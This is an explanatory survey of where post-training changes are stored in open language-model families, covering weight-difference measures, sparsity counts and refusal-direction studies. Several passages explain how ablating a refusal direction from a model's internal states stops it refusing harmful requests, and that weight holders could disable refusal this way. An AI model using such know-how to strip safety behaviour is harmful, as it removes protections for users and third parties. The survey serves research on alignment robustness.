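# Where post-training changes are stored in different families of language models

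## What post-training changes in a language model, and what it means to locate the change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns from trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and becomes a base model. A base model may answer a question or follow it with more questions, since both occur in its training text. Post-training covers all later training that shapes behavior. It uses far less data and turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, keeps to a chat format and refuses harmful requests.

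Both phases adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Knowing which weights carry the assistant's behavior matters for safety. If refusal depends on a small part of the network, anyone who has the weights can disable that part, and a defender might hope to protect it, for instance by freezing the layers that contain it. Researchers have studied this mostly in open model families, groups of models from one developer that share an architecture and training lineage: Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, Gemma from Google DeepMind, Mistral from Mistral AI, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Their answers often conflict, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers use the word "stored" in several senses.

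### A transformer layer

All these models are transformers, a design that passes a text through a stack of layers. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, which in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 4,096 entries. This vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer at position i as two additions:

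yᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of its heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current one. A head can carry the fact that a request mentions a bomb from the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. The MLP, or feed-forward part, transforms each position separately. Its first matrices compare the vector with thousands of patterns, one for each neuron. Its last matrix adds a fixed vector for each neuron, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. After the final layer, the output vocabulary matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

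The two equations leave out normalization, which keeps the vectors at a standard size. RMSNorm, the version used in all the models discussed here, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The placement of RMSNorm differs between model families and affects what a researcher measures.

### The kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the data. The model learns to give high probability to each token of a reply that a person or a stronger model wrote.

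In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a reward model about ten times as large as the language model being trained.

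Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model. It takes a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r to the same prompt and minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

Here π is the probability of the reply under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 after finding that it needed less compute than proximal policy optimization, the usual RLHF algorithm, and performed better.

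Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops the frozen copy as well. It adds the term −λ log σ(log[odds(c)/odds(r)]) to the SFT loss, where odds(c) = P(c)/(1 − P(c)), so imitation and preference training happen in one stage. Like DPO, it needs a rejected reply for every prompt, which makes it awkward to compare with SFT on identical data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, had to assemble a different dataset for it.

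Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with a check that a program can run, such as whether a math answer is correct. For the 32B version of OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 16 sampled answers per prompt with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. RLVR can work with very little data: the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,995 checkable problems for this stage, and the largest Qwen3 model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

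Developers usually run several of these methods in sequence. OLMo 2 went through SFT on 939,000 samples, DPO on 378,000 and RLVR on 29,900, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). But pretraining and post-training overlap more than their definitions suggest. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of pretraining to prepare the model for post-training, and the Qwen Team's pretraining corpus also includes synthetic instructions. A comparison of base and post-trained weights misses whatever the base model had already learned from such data.

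Many experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters and works with any of these objectives. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The researcher chooses which matrices receive an addition, so where a LoRA fine-tune stores a behavior depends partly on that choice.

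### Refusal as the test case

Most studies that try to locate post-training's changes inside a network look for refusal. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, count refusal among the key objectives of post-training. It is also easy to measure, because a model either refuses or does not, and refusals tend to open with a stock phrase. Arditi and colleagues score a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method ignores the rest of the reply, so they also score replies with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that detects harmful text.

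The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average internal states on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. To find it, Arditi and colleagues take 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, assuming that a safety-trained model refuses the harmful ones. They record the residual stream at each layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one for each layer and token. Each difference is a candidate vector r, and they keep the one that does best on two tests with further examples. Removing r from every internal state, by the formula x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx, where r̂ is r scaled to unit length, must stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding r at the layer it came from must make the model refuse harmless ones.

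Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. A jailbroken model can therefore comply while its internal states still mark the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes directions for 11 sets of refusals and finds that those for safety or content policy group apart from those for missing abilities or unclear requests. The refusal direction thus depends on which requests are averaged, so two teams using different prompts may be tracking somewhat different things.

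A direction that separates two groups of requests may not affect the model's output. Activation patching tests whether an internal state does, by replacing it with the corresponding state from another run or another model. Du and colleagues record a model's states on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and on a false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"). They then run the false statement again, replacing the state at one layer and position with its counterpart from the true run. If the output moves toward "TRUE", that state carried relevant information. Repeating the swap at every layer and position produces a map of where that information is.

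Such maps of Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements tested. The scoring sets the lower half of the range of effects to zero, so it would miss weak shifts, but the locations with strong effects clearly stayed the same. Refusal directions, however, differed between the base and post-trained models. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the post-trained one. Post-training mostly leaves facts where pretraining stored them, so refusal is a better place to look for what post-training adds.

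### Four senses of "stored"

The claim that a model stores refusal in a certain layer can mean four things. It can mean that the layer holds a large part of the weight update, which is the difference between the weights before and after training. It can mean that refusal is readable in the layer, meaning that the layer's internal states separate refused requests from answered ones. It can be a causal claim that patching or deleting something in the layer changes whether the model refuses. Or it can mean that the layer is sufficient for refusal, which a researcher tests with a weight transplant, copying the layer's weights into the base model to see whether the base model starts to refuse.

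A toy two-layer network shows how far apart these can be. One entry of its residual stream, h, equals 1 at a word that makes a request harmful and 0 elsewhere. A head in layer 1 can copy h into another entry, s, at the end of the prompt, but the head's output weight is 0 in the base model, so s stays at 0. A neuron in the layer 2 MLP has activation max(0, s − 0.5) and adds 8 times that activation to a third entry, r. Pretraining formed this neuron for passages in which somebody declines an invitation, where other heads set s. The output matrix gives "Sorry" a logit equal to r and "Sure" a constant logit of 2. On every request, the base model therefore gives "Sorry" a logit of 0 and "Sure" a logit of 2, so it complies even when the request is harmful.

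Suppose post-training changes two weights. It raises the output weight of the layer 1 head from 0 to 1, so a harmful request gives s = 1, a neuron activation of 0.5 and r = 4, and "Sorry" wins by 4 to 2. It also raises a weight in a layer 2 head from 0 to 3, which makes replies open with a heading but does not affect refusal.

If we subtract one model's weights from the other's, the largest difference is in the layer 2 head, which only affects formatting. Harmfulness can be read from the internal states of both models before layer 1, while the refusal direction at the end of the prompt is longest after the layer 2 MLP. Setting the neuron's activation to 0 eliminates refusal, although post-training didn't change the neuron. Copying the neuron's weights into the base model has no effect because the base model already has them. The base model lacks the changed weight in the layer 1 head, and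 copying that single weight is enough to make it refuse. The same head would have no effect in a base model that had never formed the neuron.

Similar cases occur in real networks. Du and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO training against toxic text left the vectors that promote toxicity in place. The model learned small offsets, spread over the network, that bypass them. Likewise, the neurons that carry refusal in Qwen, Llama and Gemma need not be the ones whose weights changed. Zhou (2026) points out in *Same Targets, Different Computation* that a change in late layers can have a large effect inside its own model while still relying on earlier computation that post-training also altered.

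### Why only relatives can be compared weight by weight

Subtraction makes sense for a base model and its descendant because post-training starts from the base model's own weights. Neuron 500 of layer 12 in the descendant is the same neuron as in the base model, slightly altered. Zhou checked that this shared numbering survives training in five base and instruction-tuned pairs from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. If post-training had rotated the internal states into new coordinates, correcting for the rotation should have changed the experiment's main measurement. The correction moved that measurement from 1.609 to 1.615 logits.

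Separately trained models do not number their neurons the same way. Reordering the neurons of an MLP does not change what the layer computes, as long as the input and output matrices follow the same order. The order is therefore arbitrary, and two training runs from different random starts arrive at different ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers with MLP matrices of identical shape, so one could subtract one model's matrices from the other's, but the result would be meaningless. Most pairs of models cannot be subtracted at all because their dimensions differ. The residual stream, for example, has 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B and 2,880 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. To compare families, researchers have to use summaries, such as the share of the weight update that falls in MLPs or the relative depth at which patching takes effect.

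### How the families differ

Those summaries depend on how each model is built and on what its developer released.

| Model | Layers | Normalization of attention and MLP | Post-training | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | inputs | SFT, DPO | base, final |
| Mistral 7B, as Zephyr | 32 | inputs | SFT, DPO | base, SFT, final |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | inputs | distillation from larger Qwen3 models | base, final |
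| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | inputs and outputs | SFT, RLHF, averaging of models | base, final |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | outputs | SFT, DPO, RLVR | base, every stage |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24 | inputs | reinforcement learning on reasoning | final |

The simplest mistake in comparing model families is to match layers by number, because models differ in depth. Layer 20 is about five eighths of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, just short of the middle of Gemma 2 9B, and close to the end of GPT-OSS 20B.

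Output normalization can leave a large weight change with almost no effect. Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and MLP block, and Gemma 3 keeps both steps (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). If training doubled every entry in the last matrix of a Gemma MLP, the output normalization would cancel the doubling, and the model would behave almost exactly as before. The same is true of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which normalize only the outputs. Output normalization can also badly distort an attempt to divide an effect among attention heads if the calculation leaves it out. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a head-by-head reconstruction for Olmo 3 that skipped this step gave 3.05, where a faithful one gives 1. Including the normalization brought it to 0.9999. The reconstruction for Llama 3.1 gave 1.0008 without any correction.

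Designs also change between generations of the same family. Qwen3 has ordinary attention in every layer. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as a repeating pattern of three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a different mechanism for carrying information along the text, followed by one layer of full attention. A finding about attention heads in Qwen3 therefore has no direct counterpart in three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers.

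Distillation trains a small model to match the output probabilities of a larger one, and developers use it at different stages. Google DeepMind used it to pretrain the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, but not the 27B version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may explain why refusal in Gemma 2 9B responds differently to the same training than refusal in Llama and Qwen, but they did not test the idea. Comparing the 9B and 27B models could begin to test it, though they also differ in size. The Qwen Team instead used distillation in post-training, for its dense Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, so their weight updates reflect imitation of a larger Qwen3 model more than reinforcement learning of their own. Google DeepMind also averaged the weights of several Gemma 2 training runs, so the released update matches no single run.

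OLMo is the family best suited to separating the stages of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues released a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can split the total weight update into SFT, DPO and RLVR parts. They also released versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists partial substitutes in other families: Tülu 3 provides SFT and DPO checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 8B, and Zephyr provides them for Mistral 7B. Qwen3 32B has no public base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so nobody outside Alibaba can compute its weight update.

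The same holds for GPT-OSS, whose mixture-of-experts MLPs raise a further problem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 32 experts per layer in the smaller model and 128 in the larger, with a router selecting four for each token. A neuron can affect only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so a change in the router could disable a refusal neuron without altering it. MLP weights make up 91% of the smaller model and 98% of the larger, so even an update spread evenly over all the weights would fall almost entirely in the MLPs.

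## Which weight matrices change in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

The simplest way to look for what post-training changed is to subtract the base model's weights from the post-trained model's. This shows only where the weights changed, which is the first sense of "stored". Researchers who have done this still disagree about whether the MLPs or attention change more, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how they measure the size of a change.

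### Two measures of change

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If W is a matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix after post-training, the relative Frobenius distance is the norm of the change divided by the norm of the original:

ε = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

Cosine similarity treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and compares their directions:

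cos = ⟨W, W′⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)

Here ⟨W, W′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose post-training changes a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) to one with rows (3, 0.3) and (0.4, 4). The change has norm 0.5 and the original matrix has norm 5, so the relative distance is 0.1. The cosine between the two matrices is 25 / (5 × 5.025), or about 0.995, only half a percent below the value of 1 for identical matrices.

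If a small change of relative distance ε does not rescale the matrix, the cosine is about 1 − ε²/2. A cosine of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a relative distance of about 0.14, so "above 0.99" is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. The cosine also does not detect rescaling, so doubling every entry gives a relative distance of 1 but leaves the cosine at 1. This matters because *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in several model families, post-training multiplies a matrix's singular values (the strengths with which it acts along its main directions) by a nearly uniform factor.

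### Eight pairs of models

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, computes both measures for eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Wang averages each measure over all the tensors in a layer, including both the weight matrices and the smaller vectors of normalization gains and biases.

| Model | Mean relative distance | Range across layers | Cosine similarity |
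|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 | above 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.991–0.995 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.990–0.995 |

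According to the abstract, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, every tensor changes, but cosine similarity stays above 0.99 and relative distance below 0.13. The detailed results differ on two points. Llama 3.2 1B has an average relative distance of 0.156, and two of the 339 tensors in Qwen2.5 7B are byte-for-byte identical. Both are small bias vectors, which the model adds to the result of a matrix multiplication. *The novelty exposed* (2026) notes that Qwen2 has such biases on its query, key and value matrices and Llama does not. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 291 tensors changed.

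Every large matrix therefore changed in both of these models. However, a matrix counts as changed if even one of its millions of entries differs by the smallest possible step, so the result does not show what share of the weights changed.

The order of the models with the smallest changes is also uncertain. In a separate calculation for three of the models, Wang gives mean distances of 0.016 for Mistral 7B v0.3 and 0.007 for Qwen2.5 3B, which reverses their order in the table. These discrepancies are far smaller than the gap between either model and Llama 3.2 1B.

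Models in the same family can change by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 8B changed less than half as much as Llama 3.2 3B. The relative distance was 0.140 for Mistral 7B v0.1 but 0.006 for v0.3, and 0.610 for the first Gemma 2B but 0.049 for Gemma 2 2B. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, released a year apart, had similar distances of 0.052 and 0.045. Model size may matter too, since Qwen2.5 0.5B changed three to four times as much as the 3B and 7B versions. Wang suggests that heavier RLHF explains the large changes in Llama 3.2, but warns that the models differ in architecture and data, so only controlled studies could separate the causes.

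Wang also compares Qwen2.5 base models with their Coder and Math versions, which were further pretrained on code or mathematics. Their cosine similarity to the base models falls to between 0.53 and 0.75, which Wang interprets as a boundary between ordinary post-training and continued pretraining. The first Gemma makes that boundary look less clear, because its instruction-tuned version is at a relative distance of 0.610 from its base model, while Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B is at only 0.36 from its own.

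Wang's results for Gemma 2 2B leave it unclear which layers changed most. Relative distance peaks at about 0.06 in layers 5 to 14 and falls to 0.022 near the end. Cosine similarity, however, declines almost steadily with depth, which would put the largest changes in the last layers. Any given cosine similarity implies a minimum relative distance, and for the late layers that minimum averages above 0.03, which is more than the reported 0.022, so at least one of the two profiles is probably wrong.

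### MLP or attention

Wang's layer averages cannot show whether the MLPs or attention changed more, because a normalization vector with a few thousand entries counts as much as an MLP matrix with tens of millions. Two other groups looked at the components separately and reached opposite conclusions.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. It plots the relative change in each layer for the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and the three MLP matrices (gate, up and down). In all three models, the MLP matrices change more on average. In the 3B model, the gate matrix, which helps set how strongly each neuron responds, stands out. The plots come without numbers, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Sun and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with their causal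 experiments, which also point to MLP neurons, but do not treat it as a causal test.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5 7B from those of its instruction-tuned version and kept only the changes above a "salience floor", whose value they don't report. All of the remaining changes were in attention matrices. From this they infer that post-training altered attention so that it sends safety signals through MLP neurons that pretraining had already formed.

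Post-training changed Qwen's MLPs as well as its attention, although the two results together suggest that the changes are stored in the MLPs in Llama and in attention in Qwen. The only identical tensors that Wang found in Qwen2.5 7B were the two biases, so all 84 of its MLP matrices differ from those of the base model.

Wang's figures also allow a rough check on how much the attention weights changed. For one middle layer in each of several models, Wang reports the attention change divided by the sum of the two norms, which is about half the relative distance. Doubling it gives 0.010 for layer 14 of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.041 for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with averages of 0.015 and 0.045 over all tensors and layers. If nearly all of Qwen's change were in attention, its attention figure should be well above the average, but in this layer it is below. One layer isn't conclusive, but this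 one provides no evidence that Qwen learns only through attention.

A threshold alone can produce this conflict, even when the underlying update is the same. Suppose training moves every attention weight by 12 units and every MLP weight by 10, and that a typical weight starts at 3,000 units in attention and 2,000 in the MLPs. The relative change is then 0.4% in attention and 0.5% in the MLPs, so the MLPs change more, as in the Llama plots. If only changes above 11 units are counted, all of them are in attention, as Liu and colleagues found in Qwen. If the MLPs hold 87% of the weights, they also account for 82% of the total squared change.

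Real models show similar reversals. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines the weight updates of models specialized for medicine. In one of them, the largest relative changes are in attention, while the MLPs account for a large share of the squared change. In another, which has the layer count and proportions of Qwen2.5 7B, the MLPs account for 87.8% of the squared change, but they also contain 87.4% of the weights. Per weight, the MLP changes are only about 2% larger than the attention changes.

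Number formats can also limit which changes survive, since a change smaller than the gap between two storable numbers may round away. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) measures what remains of LoRA fine-tuning in 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model. In the 16-bit version, the shared experts (a kind of MLP) hold 43% of the squared change and attention holds 6%. In the 8-bit version, the shared experts do not change, and attention's share rises to 12%.

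*GradES* (2025) offers weak evidence from gradients. Fine-tuning a 0.6B Qwen model produced larger gradients in the MLP matrices than in attention throughout training. Larger gradients don't necessarily mean larger weight changes, because the usual optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients before each step, and the paper's measure also favors larger matrices. Still, this Qwen model's MLPs clearly received a training signal. Gemma doesn't fit a clean split either. In the first 12 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the matrix with the lowest cosine similarity in Wang's data is an MLP down matrix, at 0.9978. In the remaining 14 layers, it is an attention key matrix, at 0.9974.

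One measurement would decide between a difference in family and a difference in method. It is the relative distance of all MLP matrices taken together, divided by the relative distance of all attention matrices taken together, with no threshold:

R = (‖ΔW_MLP‖ / ‖W_MLP‖) / (‖ΔW_attn‖ / ‖W_attn‖)

Here ΔW is the weight update. Computing R in the same way for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B would help explain the apparent family difference. If R is above 1 in both, the difference comes from the salience floor. If it is above 1 in Llama and below 1 in Qwen, these two releases really do differ, and further pairs could show whether their families do. The weights are public, and Wang's comparison of a whole pair took less than a minute. For now, the evidence favors the method as the explanation.

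### The output vocabulary matrix

Wang's averages leave out the output vocabulary matrix because it lies outside the layers. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compares this matrix in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita lists the 20 tokens it favors most and measures the average cosine similarity between pairs of their rows in the matrix.

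In Gemma, the lists of tokens are the same before and after post-training, and the average cosines differ by less than 0.003. In Qwen, several directions that favored only punctuation and brackets in the base model favor Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruction-tuned one. The average cosine for the second-strongest direction drops from 0.33 to 0.23. Other groups remain, including Korean characters and some words that Miyashita considered unsuitable to print. Miyashita concludes that post-training directly modified Qwen's matrix but not Gemma's.

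Shared embeddings might explain why the two models' matrices behaved differently, if only one of the models had them. To save memory, many small models use a single matrix as both the input embedding table and the output vocabulary matrix. Changing that matrix to adjust the model's output also changes how the model represents input tokens, and vice versa.

Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B probably both use a single vocabulary matrix for input and output. Wang measured how much extra memory a second version of a model needs when it reuses the first version's layers. Qwen2.5 3B needs 594 MiB, the size of one vocabulary matrix (151,936 tokens × 2,048 entries × 2 bytes), while Qwen2.5 7B needs 2,080 MiB, the size of two. The figure for Qwen2.5 0.5B also matches one matrix. Since the 0.5B and 3B models each use a single matrix, the 1.5B model very likely does too. The memory use of Gemma 2 2B also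 leaves room for only one.

Sharing therefore can't explain the contrast by itself, but it may have affected the Qwen result, because a change to the input matrix would also change the output matrix. Qwen2.5 7B would be a good model to test, since its input and output matrices can change independently.

The method may exaggerate the change in Qwen, because a small change to a matrix can mix two directions that have almost the same strength. For example, the main directions of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) are the two axes. Adding 0.01 to each zero entry moves the matrix by a relative distance of only 1%, but rotates the main directions by 32 degrees. In Qwen, the strengths fall only from 22.9 to 14.3 between the second direction and the twentieth, so the lists of favored tokens could switch although the matrix barely moved.

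Gemma's first ten directions are further apart, which makes them more stable. But its next ten are spaced about as tightly as Qwen's in proportion to their strength, and their token lists did not change either. This suggests that Gemma's matrix really moved less. The relative Frobenius distance of each vocabulary matrix would be a more direct test because it does not depend on how the directions are spaced.

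### Why size does not show importance

Cosine similarity and relative distance don't measure what a weight matrix does, because the weights can change a lot without affecting the output. For example, reordering the neurons of an MLP doesn't change its output, but when Wang did this in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity to the instruction-tuned MLP fell from about 1.000 to 0.002, which corresponds to a relative distance of about 1.4.

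Changes of similar size can also differ greatly in effect. In another experiment, Wang moved one layer at a time of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B back toward its base weights and measured how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text. All 16 layers lie at relative distances between 0.12 and 0.17 from the base model. The loss stayed flat or fell for 14 layers, rose by about 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) for the first layer, and rose by up to 2.76 nats for the last. At 2.76 nats, the model gave the correct next token, on average, about one sixteenth of its former probability. The experiment tested general text prediction, not refusal, but so large a difference between layers would have been hard to predict from the size of their changes.

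The direction of an update matters as well as its size. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, by Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, compares six objectives used to train one model on the same data. SFT and two variants that filter the training answers or weight them by reward moved the weights in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97, and differed mainly in how far they moved them. DPO moved the weights in unrelated directions and was the only one of the six to be clearly more accurate, with 93.5% on the GSM8K mathematics test against 87–88%. Relative distances alone would not show that DPO's update was the one that differed.

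Across Wang's eight pairs, larger weight changes correlate with larger gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (r = 0.82). This is weak evidence that a larger update does more, because there are only eight pairs and the models that changed most include some of the smallest. Raising MMLU scores is also not the main aim of post-training. Mistral 7B v0.3 changed least of the eight and gained essentially nothing on MMLU, but its update was still enough to turn a base model into an assistant. When Wang replaced all 32 of its layers with base layers, its MMLU score hardly moved, from 61.1 to 61.5, but on a dozen test prompts the model tended to continue the text instead of following the instruction.

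## How many weights change under supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Wang's finding that post-training altered every large matrix in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B does not show how many individual weights changed. Researchers report that reinforcement learning changes from 4% to 98% of a model's weights, and much of that range comes from differences in how they count.

### The claim that reinforcement learning changes few weights

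Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models from before and after a stage of training. They define update sparsity as the share of weights that stay the same:

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (number of all weights)

The models use BF16, a 16-bit number format, and a weight counts as changed if it moves by more than 10⁻⁵. By this measure, 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same during reinforcement learning, but only 6% to 15% did during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning, and six of their ten main examples use these methods.

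The changes are spread across layers. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, a similar share of weights stayed unchanged in nearly all matrices, while the normalization gains hardly changed. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports that 60–90% of weights per layer stayed unchanged, and roughly 70–80% for an 8B model trained with DPO. However, Balashov's paper covers the same two models, and many of its other figures also match those of Mukherjee and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

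Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9 over five tests, compared with 40.3 for the fully trained model. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted model scored 72.2 on the MATH500 test, compared with 69.8. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning works by updating a small subnetwork.

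### Sparse but full-rank

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a matrix's output. In four models, the updates had an average rank above 99% of the maximum, so Mukherjee and colleagues describe the updates as sparse but full-rank.

The number of weights an update changes does not determine its rank. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but can produce a full-rank update, while a rank-1 LoRA update can alter all 16.8 million entries.

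Full rank is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rank includes every direction of change, however small. Random changes to a fifth of a large matrix's entries would almost always have full rank. Reinforcement learning also doesn't seem to require so many directions. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that LoRA can match full training even at rank 1.

### The Qwen3-14B count

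Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found the opposite for Qwen3-14B. They compared the base model with three versions further trained on mathematics, two with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. About 97.8% of parameters had changed in each version. They infer that the versions behave differently because of their training objectives, not the number of parameters changed.

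This count is doubtful for two reasons. Zhu and colleagues measured what appear to be the same released models and found 68.3% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 18.8% after SFT. Bai and colleagues also report 1.44 billion changed parameters, about a tenth of a 14-billion-parameter model.

The reported sizes of the changes are also odd. They differ by less than 2% between the three versions, although SFT used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and reinforcement learning used 10⁻⁶. The Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each update. Based on the batch sizes and training lengths that Bai and colleagues list, SFT made about 140 updates and reinforcement learning at most about 560, so SFT could have moved the weights roughly twelve times as far. The comparison may have used a reference model other than the one the runs started from, which would put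 all three versions at almost the same distance from it.

### Number format, learning rate and tolerance

Correct counts of changed weights can differ for the same training run, depending on which copy of the weights is compared. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy (FP32), which the optimizer updates, and rounds it to BF16 to run the model. Neighboring BF16 values differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size, so a small update may change the FP32 copy but not the BF16 copy.

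Near 0.01, for example, BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move about 0.00003 before it rounds to a new value. *Draw Once* (2026) points out that a released BF16 model starts with every weight exactly on a storable value, as far as possible from the points where rounding would change it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.01 needs about 30 updates in the same direction to round to the next value, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ it needs only one. The learning rate alone could therefore make SFT look dense and reinforcement learning look sparse.

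Longer training gives more weights time to change. In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell as training went on and leveled off near 80%. Zhu and colleagues compare five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5B Qwen model. The two long runs on mixed data left 36–38% of weights unchanged, and the three on mathematics or code left 45–54% unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead favor the explanation that fewer weights change when the training data closely resembles what the model would write anyway. SFT on a Qwen model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged. Their main contrasting example is Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO on less familiar data, where only about 7% of weights stayed the same. But Zephyr also went through SFT, so that figure may include changes from both stages. The two explanations are compatible, since updates from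 familiar data may point in inconsistent directions and cancel before a weight reaches its next BF16 value.

Changing the tolerance can even reverse which model family has the larger share of unchanged weights. The table shows the shares that Mukherjee and colleagues found at two tolerances.

| Trained model | Family | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
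| Tülu 3 8B | Llama | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Llama | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama | SimPO | 76.4% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Mistral | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral ORPO beta | Mistral | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
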